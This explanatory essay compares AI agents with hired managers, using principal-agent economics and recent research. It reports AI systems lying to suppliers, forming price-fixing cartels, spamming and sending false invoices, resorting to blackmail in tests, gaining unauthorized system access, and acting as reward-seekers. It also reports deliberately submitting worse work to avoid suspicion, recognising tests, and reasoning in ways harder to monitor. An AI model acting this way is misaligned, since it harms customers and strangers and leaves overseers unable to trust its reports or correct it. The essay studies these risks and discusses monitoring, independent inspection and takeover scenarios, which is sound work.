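Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. In one case, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda and told another supplier that it was paying $1.00. It had asked its current supplier for that price but didn't get it. The new supplier matched the invented price.

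The best earner was also honest, so a model doesn't have to lie to do well in this test. But the models differ in many other ways, so we can't tell from the table whether a given model would have earned less by behaving better. The table also shows that behavior can change quickly from one model to the next. Claude Opus 5.5 stayed out of the cartels that its predecessor had joined, while GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers.

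Other reports describe similar conduct. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. The older Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. Futurism reported that it also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied having done so. The agents also sometimes broke their promises to each other. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it.

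Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) provides the clearest case of knowing a norm without following it. Claude Fable 5 rejected price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered proposing a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". It formed price-fixing cartels in nine of 12 runs of another business simulation, compared with four for the older Claude Opus 4.8. Seymour Cash dropped the onion contract after learning that it was illegal, but Claude Fable 5 already knew that price-fixing was illegal.

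Some norms did hold Claude Fable 5 back. It refused to commit insurance fraud even when the testers tried to make it. Andon Labs speculated that the model's limits depend more on how easily someone could detect an act than on how much harm it would do, but cautioned against reading too much into one test.

### Would they do it to real people?

A simulation may exaggerate bad behavior, because nobody in it gets hurt. Claude Fable 5 considered not paying a customer, reasoning that customers were part of the simulation. People also play ruthlessly at Monopoly, which isn't good evidence about how they treat real tenants. The instruction to care only about the bank balance also encourages a model to set other considerations aside.

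The first of these excuses doesn't apply to a test with real money. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each had $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. Together they sent 2,797 spam emails and earned nothing. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from an online forum and sent them so many messages that one user complained publicly. Qwen 3.8 sent so much email that its providers blocked it, so it sent invoices instead, charging strangers more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done. Bottleneck Labs canceled the invoices immediately.

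Most of the other agents were fairly harmless, but mainly because almost all of them chose to sleep most of the time. One slept for more than 40 hours in a row. An owner can't tell from that whether they would have respected strangers' inboxes if they had been busier.

In a later real-money test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, the designers wrote some of the missing terms into the rules. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the rules banned unsolicited sales messages and required easy refunds. Three of the newest models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, and all 15 businesses lost money. The five run by GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer version of GPT-6 Astra, lost the least, an average of $89 each, and made no sales.

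Those two rules deal with failures in earlier tests, and human contracts often gain terms in the same way. Adding a term after each failure works well when the failure is small, such as an annoying email or a missing refund, but badly when the first failure is too large to recover from.

### Managers who break the rules too

Human managers break norms as well, especially when their pay depends on it. The repair shop's mechanics invented faults even though they knew they shouldn't. Dyck and colleagues estimated that about a tenth of large American public companies commit securities fraud in an average year. Governments banned price-fixing because human managers kept doing it. In the experiments on delegation, people complied with at least a quarter of the fully dishonest requests. A human manager told to make as much money as possible in a simulated vending business might well invent a quote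 too.

The human record shows that owners usually survive having managers whose norms are imperfect, not that norms make managers honest. One reason may be that a large fraud often needs several people. Suppose a hotel manager needs a bookkeeper, a purchasing clerk and an assistant manager to help falsify the accounts. If each has a 40% chance of agreeing, the top of the range that Köbis and colleagues found for people, and they decide independently, all three will agree only about 6% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). If the helpers are machines that each comply 95% of the time, also independently, the figure is about 86%. It is closer to 95% if they are copies of one model, because copies will tend to agree to the same requests.

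Real employees don't decide independently, and each may go along because others have. The percentages also come from experiments with small sums and old models, so the gap today could be much smaller. But an AI optimizer that keeps the accounts, orders the supplies and answers the guests might not need anyone's help. An owner could restore some of the protection by giving those jobs to models from different developers, or by keeping a person in at least one of them.

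## Can training and inspection replace the constraints on managers?

The four constraints would restrain an AI optimizer less than they restrain a manager, but AI developers have methods that hotel owners never had. A developer can do something like choosing what a manager wants, rehearsing the manager's first year a thousand times and inspecting the manager's thoughts. Owners got by without these methods, so if the methods work well, the human record could make delegating to AI seem more dangerous than it is.

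### The case that AI is easier to control

A new manager may have gambling debts to pay or a cousin's laundry business to favor. The owner didn't create these interests and can't remove them, so the owner has to make honest work pay better than theft. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that economists treat human agents as strategic because they have interests of their own, whereas an AI's designer sets its goal. In principle, the AI's goal then matches the designer's, and the AI needs no incentive to behave well.

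Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope gave an early and confident version of this argument in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*. They called AIs "white boxes" because developers can read and change every number inside them, while parents and employers can influence a human brain only from outside. Developers can also test an AI in many simulated situations and retrain it when it misbehaves.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) offer a more cautious version. They found that a small amount of training in ethical reasoning can improve an AI's conduct in situations quite unlike the training, and they are hopeful that such methods will keep working on future models. They also say that aligning superintelligent AI is still unsolved.

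An AI learns from the reward its designers write, which may differ from what they meant. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call an AI "weakly strategic" when this difference leads it to score well on its own reward at people's expense, which can happen even with ordinary systems. A "strongly strategic" AI might manipulate people or rewrite its own reward. An AI that expected its designers to change its reward might also hide information from them to prevent this. So a mistake in training can give an AI the kind of conflict of interest that a manager has because of interests outside the job.

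### Teaching an AI what to want

After Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in Anthropic's 2025 tests, Kutasov and colleagues looked for training that would prevent such behavior, even in situations the training didn't cover. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in Claude's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations. When the model had to act on its own, it fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about badly behaved AIs.

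In most of their experiments, the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4 with three kinds of fictional trap, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They measured the training material in tokens, which are short fragments of text.

| Extra training | How often the model misbehaved |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 30 million tokens of examples in which an AI resists similar traps | 15% |
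| A similar amount, in which the AI also reasons about its ethics | About 3% |
| 85 million tokens of the same kind | About 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

The last row is the best evidence for the hopeful case. In its training material, a person faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, yet the training carried over to traps where the AI itself had to act. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated check for bad behavior. Training directly on traps improved results on similar traps but not on separate audits. Misbehavior rose to 19% when Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave, so the quality of the advice mattered a lot.

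In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. This kind of improvement also survived later training. Giving a dishonest human manager similar stories to read would probably be less effective.

These results show that developers can partly shape an AI's aims, but not that they can do so reliably. Kutasov and colleagues tested a limited set of failures, and they don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if other parts of its training rewarded cheating. Newer models have also misbehaved outside fictional scenarios. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. The UK's AI Security Institute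 (AISI), a government research body, reported another incident in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet.

The models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) partly blames poor operational security. But it also identifies two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. The second fault should worry an owner who plans to give an AI a modest target, because a modest target is also a narrow task.

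### An AI that works for its grader

Developers now use a lot of reinforcement learning to train models. A grader, usually automatic, scores the model's work, and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. A model can earn high scores because it has the goals its developers intended, or because it has learned to work out what the grader rewards. Both lead to the same behavior as long as the grader rewards the right things.

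Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to tell them apart. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents, according to which the grader rewards one style of computer code and users prefer the opposite style. A second copy got similar documents with the preferences swapped. They then calculated

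gap = share of code in style A when the grader wants A − share in style A when the grader wants B

The gap would be negative for a model that serves its users and positive for one that serves its grader. Højmark and colleagues used invented documents because a capable model might disbelieve a claim in its instructions or recognize it as a test. When they tried the method on models they had trained to please a known party, it usually identified that party.

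The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), applies the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. The team made 36 altered copies of each version and gave them 14 coding tests. Later versions sided with the grader more strongly on average, though the increase was clear on only some tests. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership instead, the gap changed much less.

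The next experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but couldn't finish its task without that tool. In each condition, the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
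|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version of the model was honest mainly when it predicted that honesty would score well, like a manager who keeps perfect accounts only in the years when the auditor visits. Somebody who saw only the last column would miss this and conclude that training had made the model more honest.

The team also tested a model that other researchers had trained to cheat for reward. Its average gap in favor of the grader was 33 percentage points without that training and 86 with it. For a second model trained to cheat, the gap rose much less, from 2 points to 15.

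The percentages don't show how current products behave, because o3 is an old model and these versions had no safety training. The experiment is more useful for explaining why this fault might be hard to remove. A model that predicts its grader correctly gets the same score as one that shares its developers' aims, so the score gives no basis for changing it. Training against misbehavior may only make the model better at predicting what the grader checks. Belrose and Pope are right that developers can change every number in a model, but that helps only if developers can tell which changes to make.

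Reward-seeking also complicates the claim that an AI needs no wage. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* suggests that developers satisfy an AI's unintended preferences when they can easily do so, and gives reward-seeking as a leading example. An AI that received its reward for acting safely would have less to gain from taking control, and might be more willing to reveal what it wants. This wage could be far smaller than a manager's rent. But the developer can withhold it only after noticing dangerous behavior, just as the hotel owner can punish a thief only after catching one. Some preferences may also be impossible to satisfy fully, such as the July agents' wish to be certain that their answers would count.

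### A thousand trial shifts

An AI is much easier to test than a manager because its developer can copy it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a manager would steal on 1% of the nights when stealing is easy. An owner who arranges ten such nights has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.99<sup>10</sup>). If an AI has the same flaw and its developer runs copies of it through 1,000 such nights, that chance is only about one in 23,000 (0.99<sup>1000</sup>).

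If the AI recognizes 99% of these nights as tests and behaves perfectly on them, only about ten of the thousand can still reveal a problem, and the chance of seeing nothing wrong is back to about 90%. Running more tests helps much less than making them harder to recognize.

Current models sometimes recognize tests. Højmark and colleagues found that a model may side with users in an experiment because it has worked out that the experimenters want it to. They also cite an incident from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos. A model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

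Cotra's eight-year-old heir faces the same difficulty when running a work trial. The developer has better tools than the child for getting around it, because the developer can vary a test thousands of times and compare the AI's actions with its reasoning.

### Reading an AI's thoughts

The simplest way to find out what an AI is thinking is to read its reasoning. Many models write this out before they act, and developers commonly have another AI check both the reasoning and the actions. The investigators of the July break-in learned about the agents' motives this way. A human manager who planned to steal from the hotel would be unlikely to leave the owner such a detailed record of his thinking.

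But the notes are becoming less useful. In May, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) described how people's ability to oversee AI was likely to erode, drawing partly on interviews with 25 experts. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make AI possible to monitor were weakening in the institute's tests of new models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that some were weakening faster than the institute had expected.

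One cause is that models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and that OpenAI has found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet in OpenAI's own test, GPT-6 Astra stayed within its permissions better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. A new model may therefore behave better than the old one while giving people less evidence about why.

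Developers can also examine the model's internal activity, which consists of long lists of numbers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for translating these lists into words. The method trains one copy of a model to describe a list in ordinary language and a second copy to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. If the reconstruction is close, the description has kept much of the original information.

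Anthropic used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found cases where the model believed it was in a test but didn't say so. A developer needs to know this when interpreting a thousand trial shifts. But the method's training rewards accurate reconstruction, not true or readable descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods.

Researchers are still far from understanding everything inside a model. Lindsey's team at Anthropic once aimed to explain fully how models work but now focuses on safety research that could help within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, as Smith and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Anthropic already uses tools that translate internal activity in some of its monitoring, but Lindsey's team doesn't think they are reliable enough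 to be the main defense. The team also finds that training meant to shape Claude's character often changes its behavior only in narrow contexts, a less hopeful picture than Kutasov and colleagues gave in May.

### Inspectors in the building

A developer that trains, tests and examines its own AI still has a commercial reason to view the results favorably. Governments address a similar problem by placing examiners inside large banks. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff would receive access similar to that of its own employees, and the company compared them to bank examiners. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment, a workspace and use of internal tools.

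Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. These include customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built, according to Сизов (2026) in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what the redaction covers.

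These terms are better than the previous ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of the company's August report using only that report, and Anthropic could have blocked the review's publication. Anthropic neither blocked nor redacted it. METR has also disagreed with the company in public. In *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, it judged that a February report didn't adequately support the conclusion that the risk of catastrophe was very low.

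Even narrow categories can cover a lot. METR published its November assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but it means outsiders have to trust METR's judgment instead of checking it.

SE Gyges (2026) had already argued in September, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, that METR couldn't be a meaningful check on the company because it has too few staff and Anthropic can take back any authority it grants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges thinks similar ties would disqualify an accountant from an audit. The objection about authority seems stronger. METR can embarrass Anthropic but can't stop a training run, whereas a bank can't dismiss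 its examiners, and the government behind them can order it to change.

OpenAI announced a similar program in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire each examine an agreed part of its work and publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Using four organizations makes it less likely that one group's friendships or blind spots will decide the outcome. But agreeing on the scope lets OpenAI influence where they look.

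### Which advantages are likely to last

The ability to copy, test and retrain an AI is an advantage over hiring a manager, and it should grow as developers use AI to write and run more of the tests. Developers can partly shape an AI's aims today, and better training material could help, but Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to increase as companies use more reinforcement learning and models become more aware of their situation. Reading an AI's written reasoning is useful now but seems to be getting less useful. Tools for examining its internal activity are improving, but nobody knows whether they will be good enough before the written reasoning stops being informative. Outside inspection is new, and its future depends on whether companies keep allowing it or governments require it.

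These methods can also fail together. An AI whose goal is to please its grader, and which recognizes tests and reasons without writing it down, could pass its training, a thousand trial shifts and a check of its written reasoning. The constraints on managers overlap too, but a manager who isn't afraid of being fired may still be afraid of prison. Examining internal activity is especially valuable because it doesn't depend on what the AI chooses to say or do, and inspectors with enough access can do it too.

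The advantages also belong mainly to the developer. A hotel owner who rents an AI can't retrain it or read its internal activity, and has to rely on the developer, which may have been too optimistic about its own product. An AI satisficer that builds a successor might have full access to it, but would have little reason to check anything except whether the successor will reach the target.

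## Which lessons from corporate delegation carry over to AI, and which understate the risk?

Some lessons from corporate delegation apply to any agent that pursues a goal, so they should hold for an AI optimizer too. Others hold only because of the four constraints on managers: limited ability, the threat of dismissal, law and social norms. These lessons may make delegating to AI look safer than it is.

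| Lesson | Why it holds for managers | Constraint it relies on | Likely error when applied to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarding one task draws effort from tasks nobody measures | The manager gains more from the rewarded task | None | Small, though the neglect may go further |
| The right to decide means little without information | An uninformed owner approves what the manager proposes | None | Small, though the owner may know even less |
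| Losses stay close to the manager's rent | Stealing usually doesn't pay | Law, dismissal, limited ability | Understates the largest losses |
| Slack is the usual failure | People get tired and like a quiet life | Limited ability and drive | Understates the risk of doing far too much |
| Reputation keeps agents honest | A bad record costs the manager future jobs | Dismissal, norms | Understates the risk from agents that don't want future jobs |
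| Competition between agents lowers rents | The owner can switch to a rival | Law, and people's limited ability to coordinate | Overstates what agents cost, understates failures they share |

### Paying for what you can measure

Many employees earn a fixed wage even when their employer could easily measure part of their work. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explained this with a model in which an agent divides effort among several tasks and earns

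a × (measured result) + b

where a is the rate of the bonus and b is a fixed wage. Raising a makes the agent work harder on the measured task, but it also makes every hour spent on anything else more expensive for the agent.

One of their examples is a contractor remodeling a house. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not the contractor's courtesy or attention to detail, and a job done with no care at all is worthless. The contractor enjoys a certain amount of work and, on a fixed wage, will divide it between speed and care however the homeowner asks. With any bonus for speed, however small, the contractor earns the most by spending no time on care, so the homeowner does best to offer no bonus. This may be why home remodeling contracts seldom reward finishing on time, while commercial construction contracts often do. Commercial buyers can specify and check quality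 more easily.

Most jobs are less extreme. Suppose an extra unit of sales work is worth 10 to our hotel owner and an extra unit of upkeep is worth 8, but the owner can measure only sales. If each extra unit of sales work leads the manager to do half a unit less upkeep, the best bonus is 10 − (0.5 × 8) = 6 per unit, even if the sales figures are perfectly accurate. If upkeep were worth more than 20, the owner would do best to penalize sales. If sales work made upkeep easier, the best bonus would be above 10.

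Fast-food chains offer some support for the theory. The owner of a franchised restaurant keeps at least 90% of each extra dollar of sales, while the manager of a nearly identical company-owned restaurant typically gets no bonus. Franchisees bear the cost if they neglect their kitchens, so the chain can give them strong incentives without worrying much about neglect.

This applies readily to AI because it doesn't depend on what the agent fears or how it grew up. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that designers often mistake several tasks for one. "Get coffee" means "get coffee and don't hurt anyone in the break room." It is easier to reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly than for letting other drivers merge, so designers may have to reward speed less than they could.

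The reasons for neglecting upkeep differ slightly for an AI, though. A manager neglects it partly for lack of time, while an AI that can run many copies of itself could handle both sales and upkeep. But the hotel's money is still limited, and a dollar not spent on the roof still counts as profit.

Weaker incentives are also harder to give an AI. They work on the contractor because he weighs the bonus against effort he would rather avoid, and will do some careful work for no bonus. An AI that cares only about profit will make the same choices whether a dollar of profit earns it one point or a thousand. Its designers have to add something else for it to care about, or set a level above which more profit doesn't count.

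A target does the second of these. Suppose a hotel has a $30,000 repair budget, and its AI manager has a profit target of $100,000, which is the owner's 5%. If the hotel is on course for $105,000, the AI doesn't need to cut repairs. If it is on course for $85,000, the AI can reach the target by cutting $15,000. A profit maximizer would cut all $30,000 in both cases. But if the hotel is on course for $70,000 or less, the AI with the target will also cut the whole budget. A modest target therefore protects repairs much less in bad years than in good ones.

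Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedies may suit AI better. An employer who can't measure performance can restrict what the agent does instead, which is why a firm might limit personal errands at work more for a salaried clerk than for a salesperson on commission. The hotel owner could deny the AI access to the repair budget. Employers can also put the easily measured tasks into one job with strong incentives and the rest into another. One AI could set room prices while a person, or a different AI, looked after the building.

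### The right to decide

An owner who can veto everything the manager does may still control very little. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority." In their model, a principal and an agent each try to learn which of several projects are good. The principal picks her own favorite if she finds out, and otherwise approves whatever the agent recommends, because she might choose something worse herself.

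Let p be the chance that the owner learns about the projects and q the chance that the manager does. B is what the owner gains from her own favorite, and c is the share of B she can expect from the manager's favorite. Before counting the cost of finding out, she expects

pB + (1 − p)qcB

Suppose B is 100, c is 0.6, p is 0.3 and q is 0.8. The owner gets her own choice 30% of the time, the manager gets his 56% of the time, and nothing happens the other 14%. The owner's expected payoff is 63.6.

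Now suppose an AI with an occupancy target proposes 2,000 price changes a day, and the owner has time to check 20, so p is 0.01. The AI always knows its options, so q is 1. The AI's choice now prevails 99% of the time, although the owner can veto any change. She has lost nearly all her real authority, but her expected payoff is only 3.2 lower, at 60.4.

That small loss depends on the agent's favorite project never being worse for the principal than doing nothing, an assumption Aghion and Tirole discuss in a footnote. If 5% of the AI's proposals would instead cost her 2,000, approving one unchecked is worth (0.95 × 60) − (0.05 × 2,000) = −43 on average. She should then approve a proposal only if the AI gives her verifiable evidence that it isn't one of the disastrous ones. Law and norms rule out most disastrous proposals from human managers, so owners can usually sign proposals without reading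 them. The lesson that authority requires information carries over to AI, where owners can't rely on signing without reading.

Subordinates may also prefer to keep their bosses uninformed. In the model, a subordinate whose aims differ enough from the boss's does better by withholding what he knows, because an informed boss would overrule him. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield see a parallel in the off switch, which gives people formal authority over an AI. A strategic AI might leave the switch working but withhold the information people need to decide when to use it.

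Owners can supervise an AI more strictly than a human manager in one respect. Aghion and Tirole found that a principal may gain from staying ignorant, since a manager who expects to be overruled has less reason to investigate anything. An AI trained to be thorough may not need that encouragement, so its owner can watch it more closely with less risk of discouraging it from investigating.

### Rents, slack and reputation

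The other four lessons need more care. An owner's losses stay near the manager's rent only while the manager can expect to end up worse off by stealing. If the threat of court or dismissal doesn't deter an AI, an owner who gives it control of the payroll account should plan for losing all the money in it, even if the AI costs only $200 a month.

Economists also expect hired agents to do too little. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, note that most people dislike work, while developers can in principle design an AI's reward so that it never shirks. Owners would then save the cost of making agents work hard. But when American managers became harder to remove, they seem to have preferred a quiet life to expanding their firms, and an AI without that preference would have one less reason to stop.

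Reputation disciplines managers because future employers can find out who they are and what they did. Hadfield and Koh point out that the systems that make this possible, such as legal identity and registration, don't yet exist for AI agents. Agents might also erase or falsify their records. In one model they cite, cooperation always breaks down if long-lived agents can tamper with their records, but can survive if agents have moderate lifespans.

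Owners could learn far more from an AI's record than from a manager's. If 10,000 hotels use the same model for a year, the next owner can draw on 10,000 hotel-years of experience, more than any manager could accumulate. But the record goes out of date quickly, because a new version may behave differently. Concern for a good record also mainly restrains the developer, who wants to keep selling the model, rather than the model itself.

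### Competition among copies

If one manager asks for too much, the owner can hire another. AI should make this easier, because training a good manager takes years, while copying a good AI takes little more than computing power. An owner choosing between rival developers with equally good models should therefore pay little more than the cost of running one.

But competition lowers the price of an agent without necessarily removing its faults. If every copy of a model would put off the same repairs, the owner can hire the cheapest copy and still get a leaking roof. Hadfield and Koh warn that copies used within and between firms may make the same mistakes at the same time, so the mistakes don't cancel out. They mention the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when about $1 trillion of market value disappeared in 15 minutes and automated trading probably made the crash worse.

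Agents that ought to compete may also act together. In experiments, pricing algorithms that learned independently ended up charging more than the competitive price. Economists found evidence of the same thing in Germany's retail gasoline market after algorithmic pricing arrived in 2017. One explanation is that the algorithms stop trying price cuts too early to learn that undercutting a rival can be profitable. In one study, forcing them to experiment more pushed prices back toward the competitive level. A human cartel needs meetings or messages that investigators can look for, but these algorithms kept prices high without any agreement.

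AI agents might also be able to read each other's code. In a one-time prisoner's dilemma, two programs can then each cooperate if the other's code shows it will do the same, so neither gains by betraying the other. This is useful if the owner wants two agents to work together, but dangerous if one is supposed to report the other for cheating. Buying the second agent from a different developer is sensible, though the German pricing algorithms suggest that separate ownership doesn't guarantee that agents will compete.

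An earlier draft of *An Economy of AI Agents* describes a more extreme possibility, from a model by the economists Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes. Machines in the model can make either goods for people or more machines. Some "mutant" machines tend to multiply faster, and buyers can't perfectly tell them apart from normal ones. In every stable outcome, the mutants take over, machines make only more machines, and human consumption falls to zero. This isn't a forecast, but it shows that competition can select agents for something other than serving their owners.

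### Will the institutions hold?

Law, markets and professional norms limit managers from outside, and they could also limit the companies that use AI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect this in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They argue that people should worry less about how capable AI becomes and more about how much power organizations give it. In their view, an AI has to prove reliable in less important tasks before it can make important decisions. They would therefore expect a robot that stole paperclips because someone told it to fetch them quickly to fail at the less important tasks, and its owner to shut it down and redesign it.

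They expect market forces to do most of this, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. Self-driving cars are their main example. Waymo, the most careful of four large companies, became the leader. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its license and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But they concede that this didn't happen with social media, where it is much harder to prove that a product caused the harm. They also acknowledge that some companies may be so large that a single failure could be a catastrophe, and they leave military AI out of their analysis.

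This is a good answer to the complaint that an AI doesn't fear prison or unemployment, because its owner does. It is weaker against an AI that behaves well in minor roles because it expects to get more power later. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem and think developers have many advantages, such as the ability to examine a model's internal workings. They also expect that AI won't become much more capable than people working with AI, which would make control easier. If that is wrong, much of their optimism is unfounded. They are skeptical of having a person approve each action, because either the person tends to become a rubber stamp, like Aghion and Tirole's uninformed principal, or the safer firm loses to a less careful one.

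The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes several of these claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control is enough without alignment. Several incidents in 2026 also raise problems for the 2025 essay. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, describe OpenAI agents that communicated through an old wiki despite restrictions, others that attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious code, and the break-in at Hugging Face. The agents reached these outside targets during testing, which is meant to catch such behavior.

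Narayanan and Kapoor propose resilience as an alternative to drastic restrictions on AI. By resilience they mean making society better at withstanding and recovering from harm. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they admit that the American government has done too little to build resilience, because doing so requires many agencies and legislators to work well together. This admission is serious because they rely on ordinary institutions to limit AI.

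A different worry is that institutions could keep working but stop serving people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these institutions need people's work and cooperation. About 60% of American GDP pays for labor and about 70% is consumer spending, so firms depend on people's work and compete for their money. States need taxpayers and soldiers, which historically gave rulers a reason to educate people and extend political rights.

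If AI replaces people in these roles, the second reason disappears and the first gets weaker. Suppose forty people work at the hotel, pay taxes to the town and vote there. If AI replaces them, the town council depends more on the hotel's owner and less on the town's residents. Kulveit and colleagues think a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens. AI companies could also use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion, which would make the change harder to resist. This could happen without any AI plotting against anybody, and making each AI obey its designers wouldn't prevent it. Kulveit and colleagues add that we may underestimate how much institutions depend on people because we have never seen institutions that don't.

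The theory has its own assumptions. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume AI will keep progressing without interruption. Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, argue that replacing people is only one direction AI could take, and that developers could put more effort into systems that help people work. If they did, institutions would need people for longer. But firms that save money by replacing staff have a reason to choose otherwise.

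These two accounts mostly concern different failures, so they conflict less than they seem to. The market punishes a firm whose AI crashes cars or steals paperclips, but rewards one whose AI does exactly what its owner wants and replaces forty employees. The institutions that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on could therefore protect owners from misbehaving agents for years, while the success of obedient ones slowly weakened those institutions.

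### When the principal is a machine

So far the principal has been a person or a company, but it can also be an AI satisficer that appoints a successor. Such an AI has no board to question its choice and no owners who want the roof repaired as well as a 5% return. It also has no legal standing, so it can't sue the successor for breaking their agreement.

The record of hired managers therefore matches neither the AI that delegates nor its successor, and even the two lessons that need no constraints work differently. Holmstrom and Milgrom's homeowner accepts slower work to get careful work. A satisficer whose goal is nine paperclips has no second task to protect, so it has no reason to weaken the successor's incentive to make paperclips. The successor still neglects everything else, but the harm falls on other people.

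A satisficer might know far more about its successor than a hotel owner knows about her manager, since it may be able to read the successor's code. In Aghion and Tirole's model, that knowledge should give it real authority. But suppose the satisficer understands ten plans perfectly and six of them meet its target. A human owner who knew as much would pick the one she liked best. The satisficer has no preference among the six, so the successor can decide which to carry out, even if one of them would flood the town. This leads to the handover Armstrong worried about, but through indifference rather than ignorance.

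Reading code could also partly replace courts. A satisficer might appoint only successors whose code commits them to stop at the ninth paperclip. But today's AI models are too opaque for anyone to confirm such a commitment by reading them, and the satisficer would still need a reason to want one.

The four constraints can still apply to a machine principal through the people responsible for it. Hadfield and Koh discuss, as one option, requiring every AI agent that makes contracts to be registered to a person or company legally accountable for what it does. They note that foreseeability is a problem here too, because an instruction such as "go make $1 million" specifies almost nothing about how to do it. Extending the rule to successors would at least make a named person accountable for each handover, but if that person couldn't judge the successor, they would have only formal authority over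 the handover.
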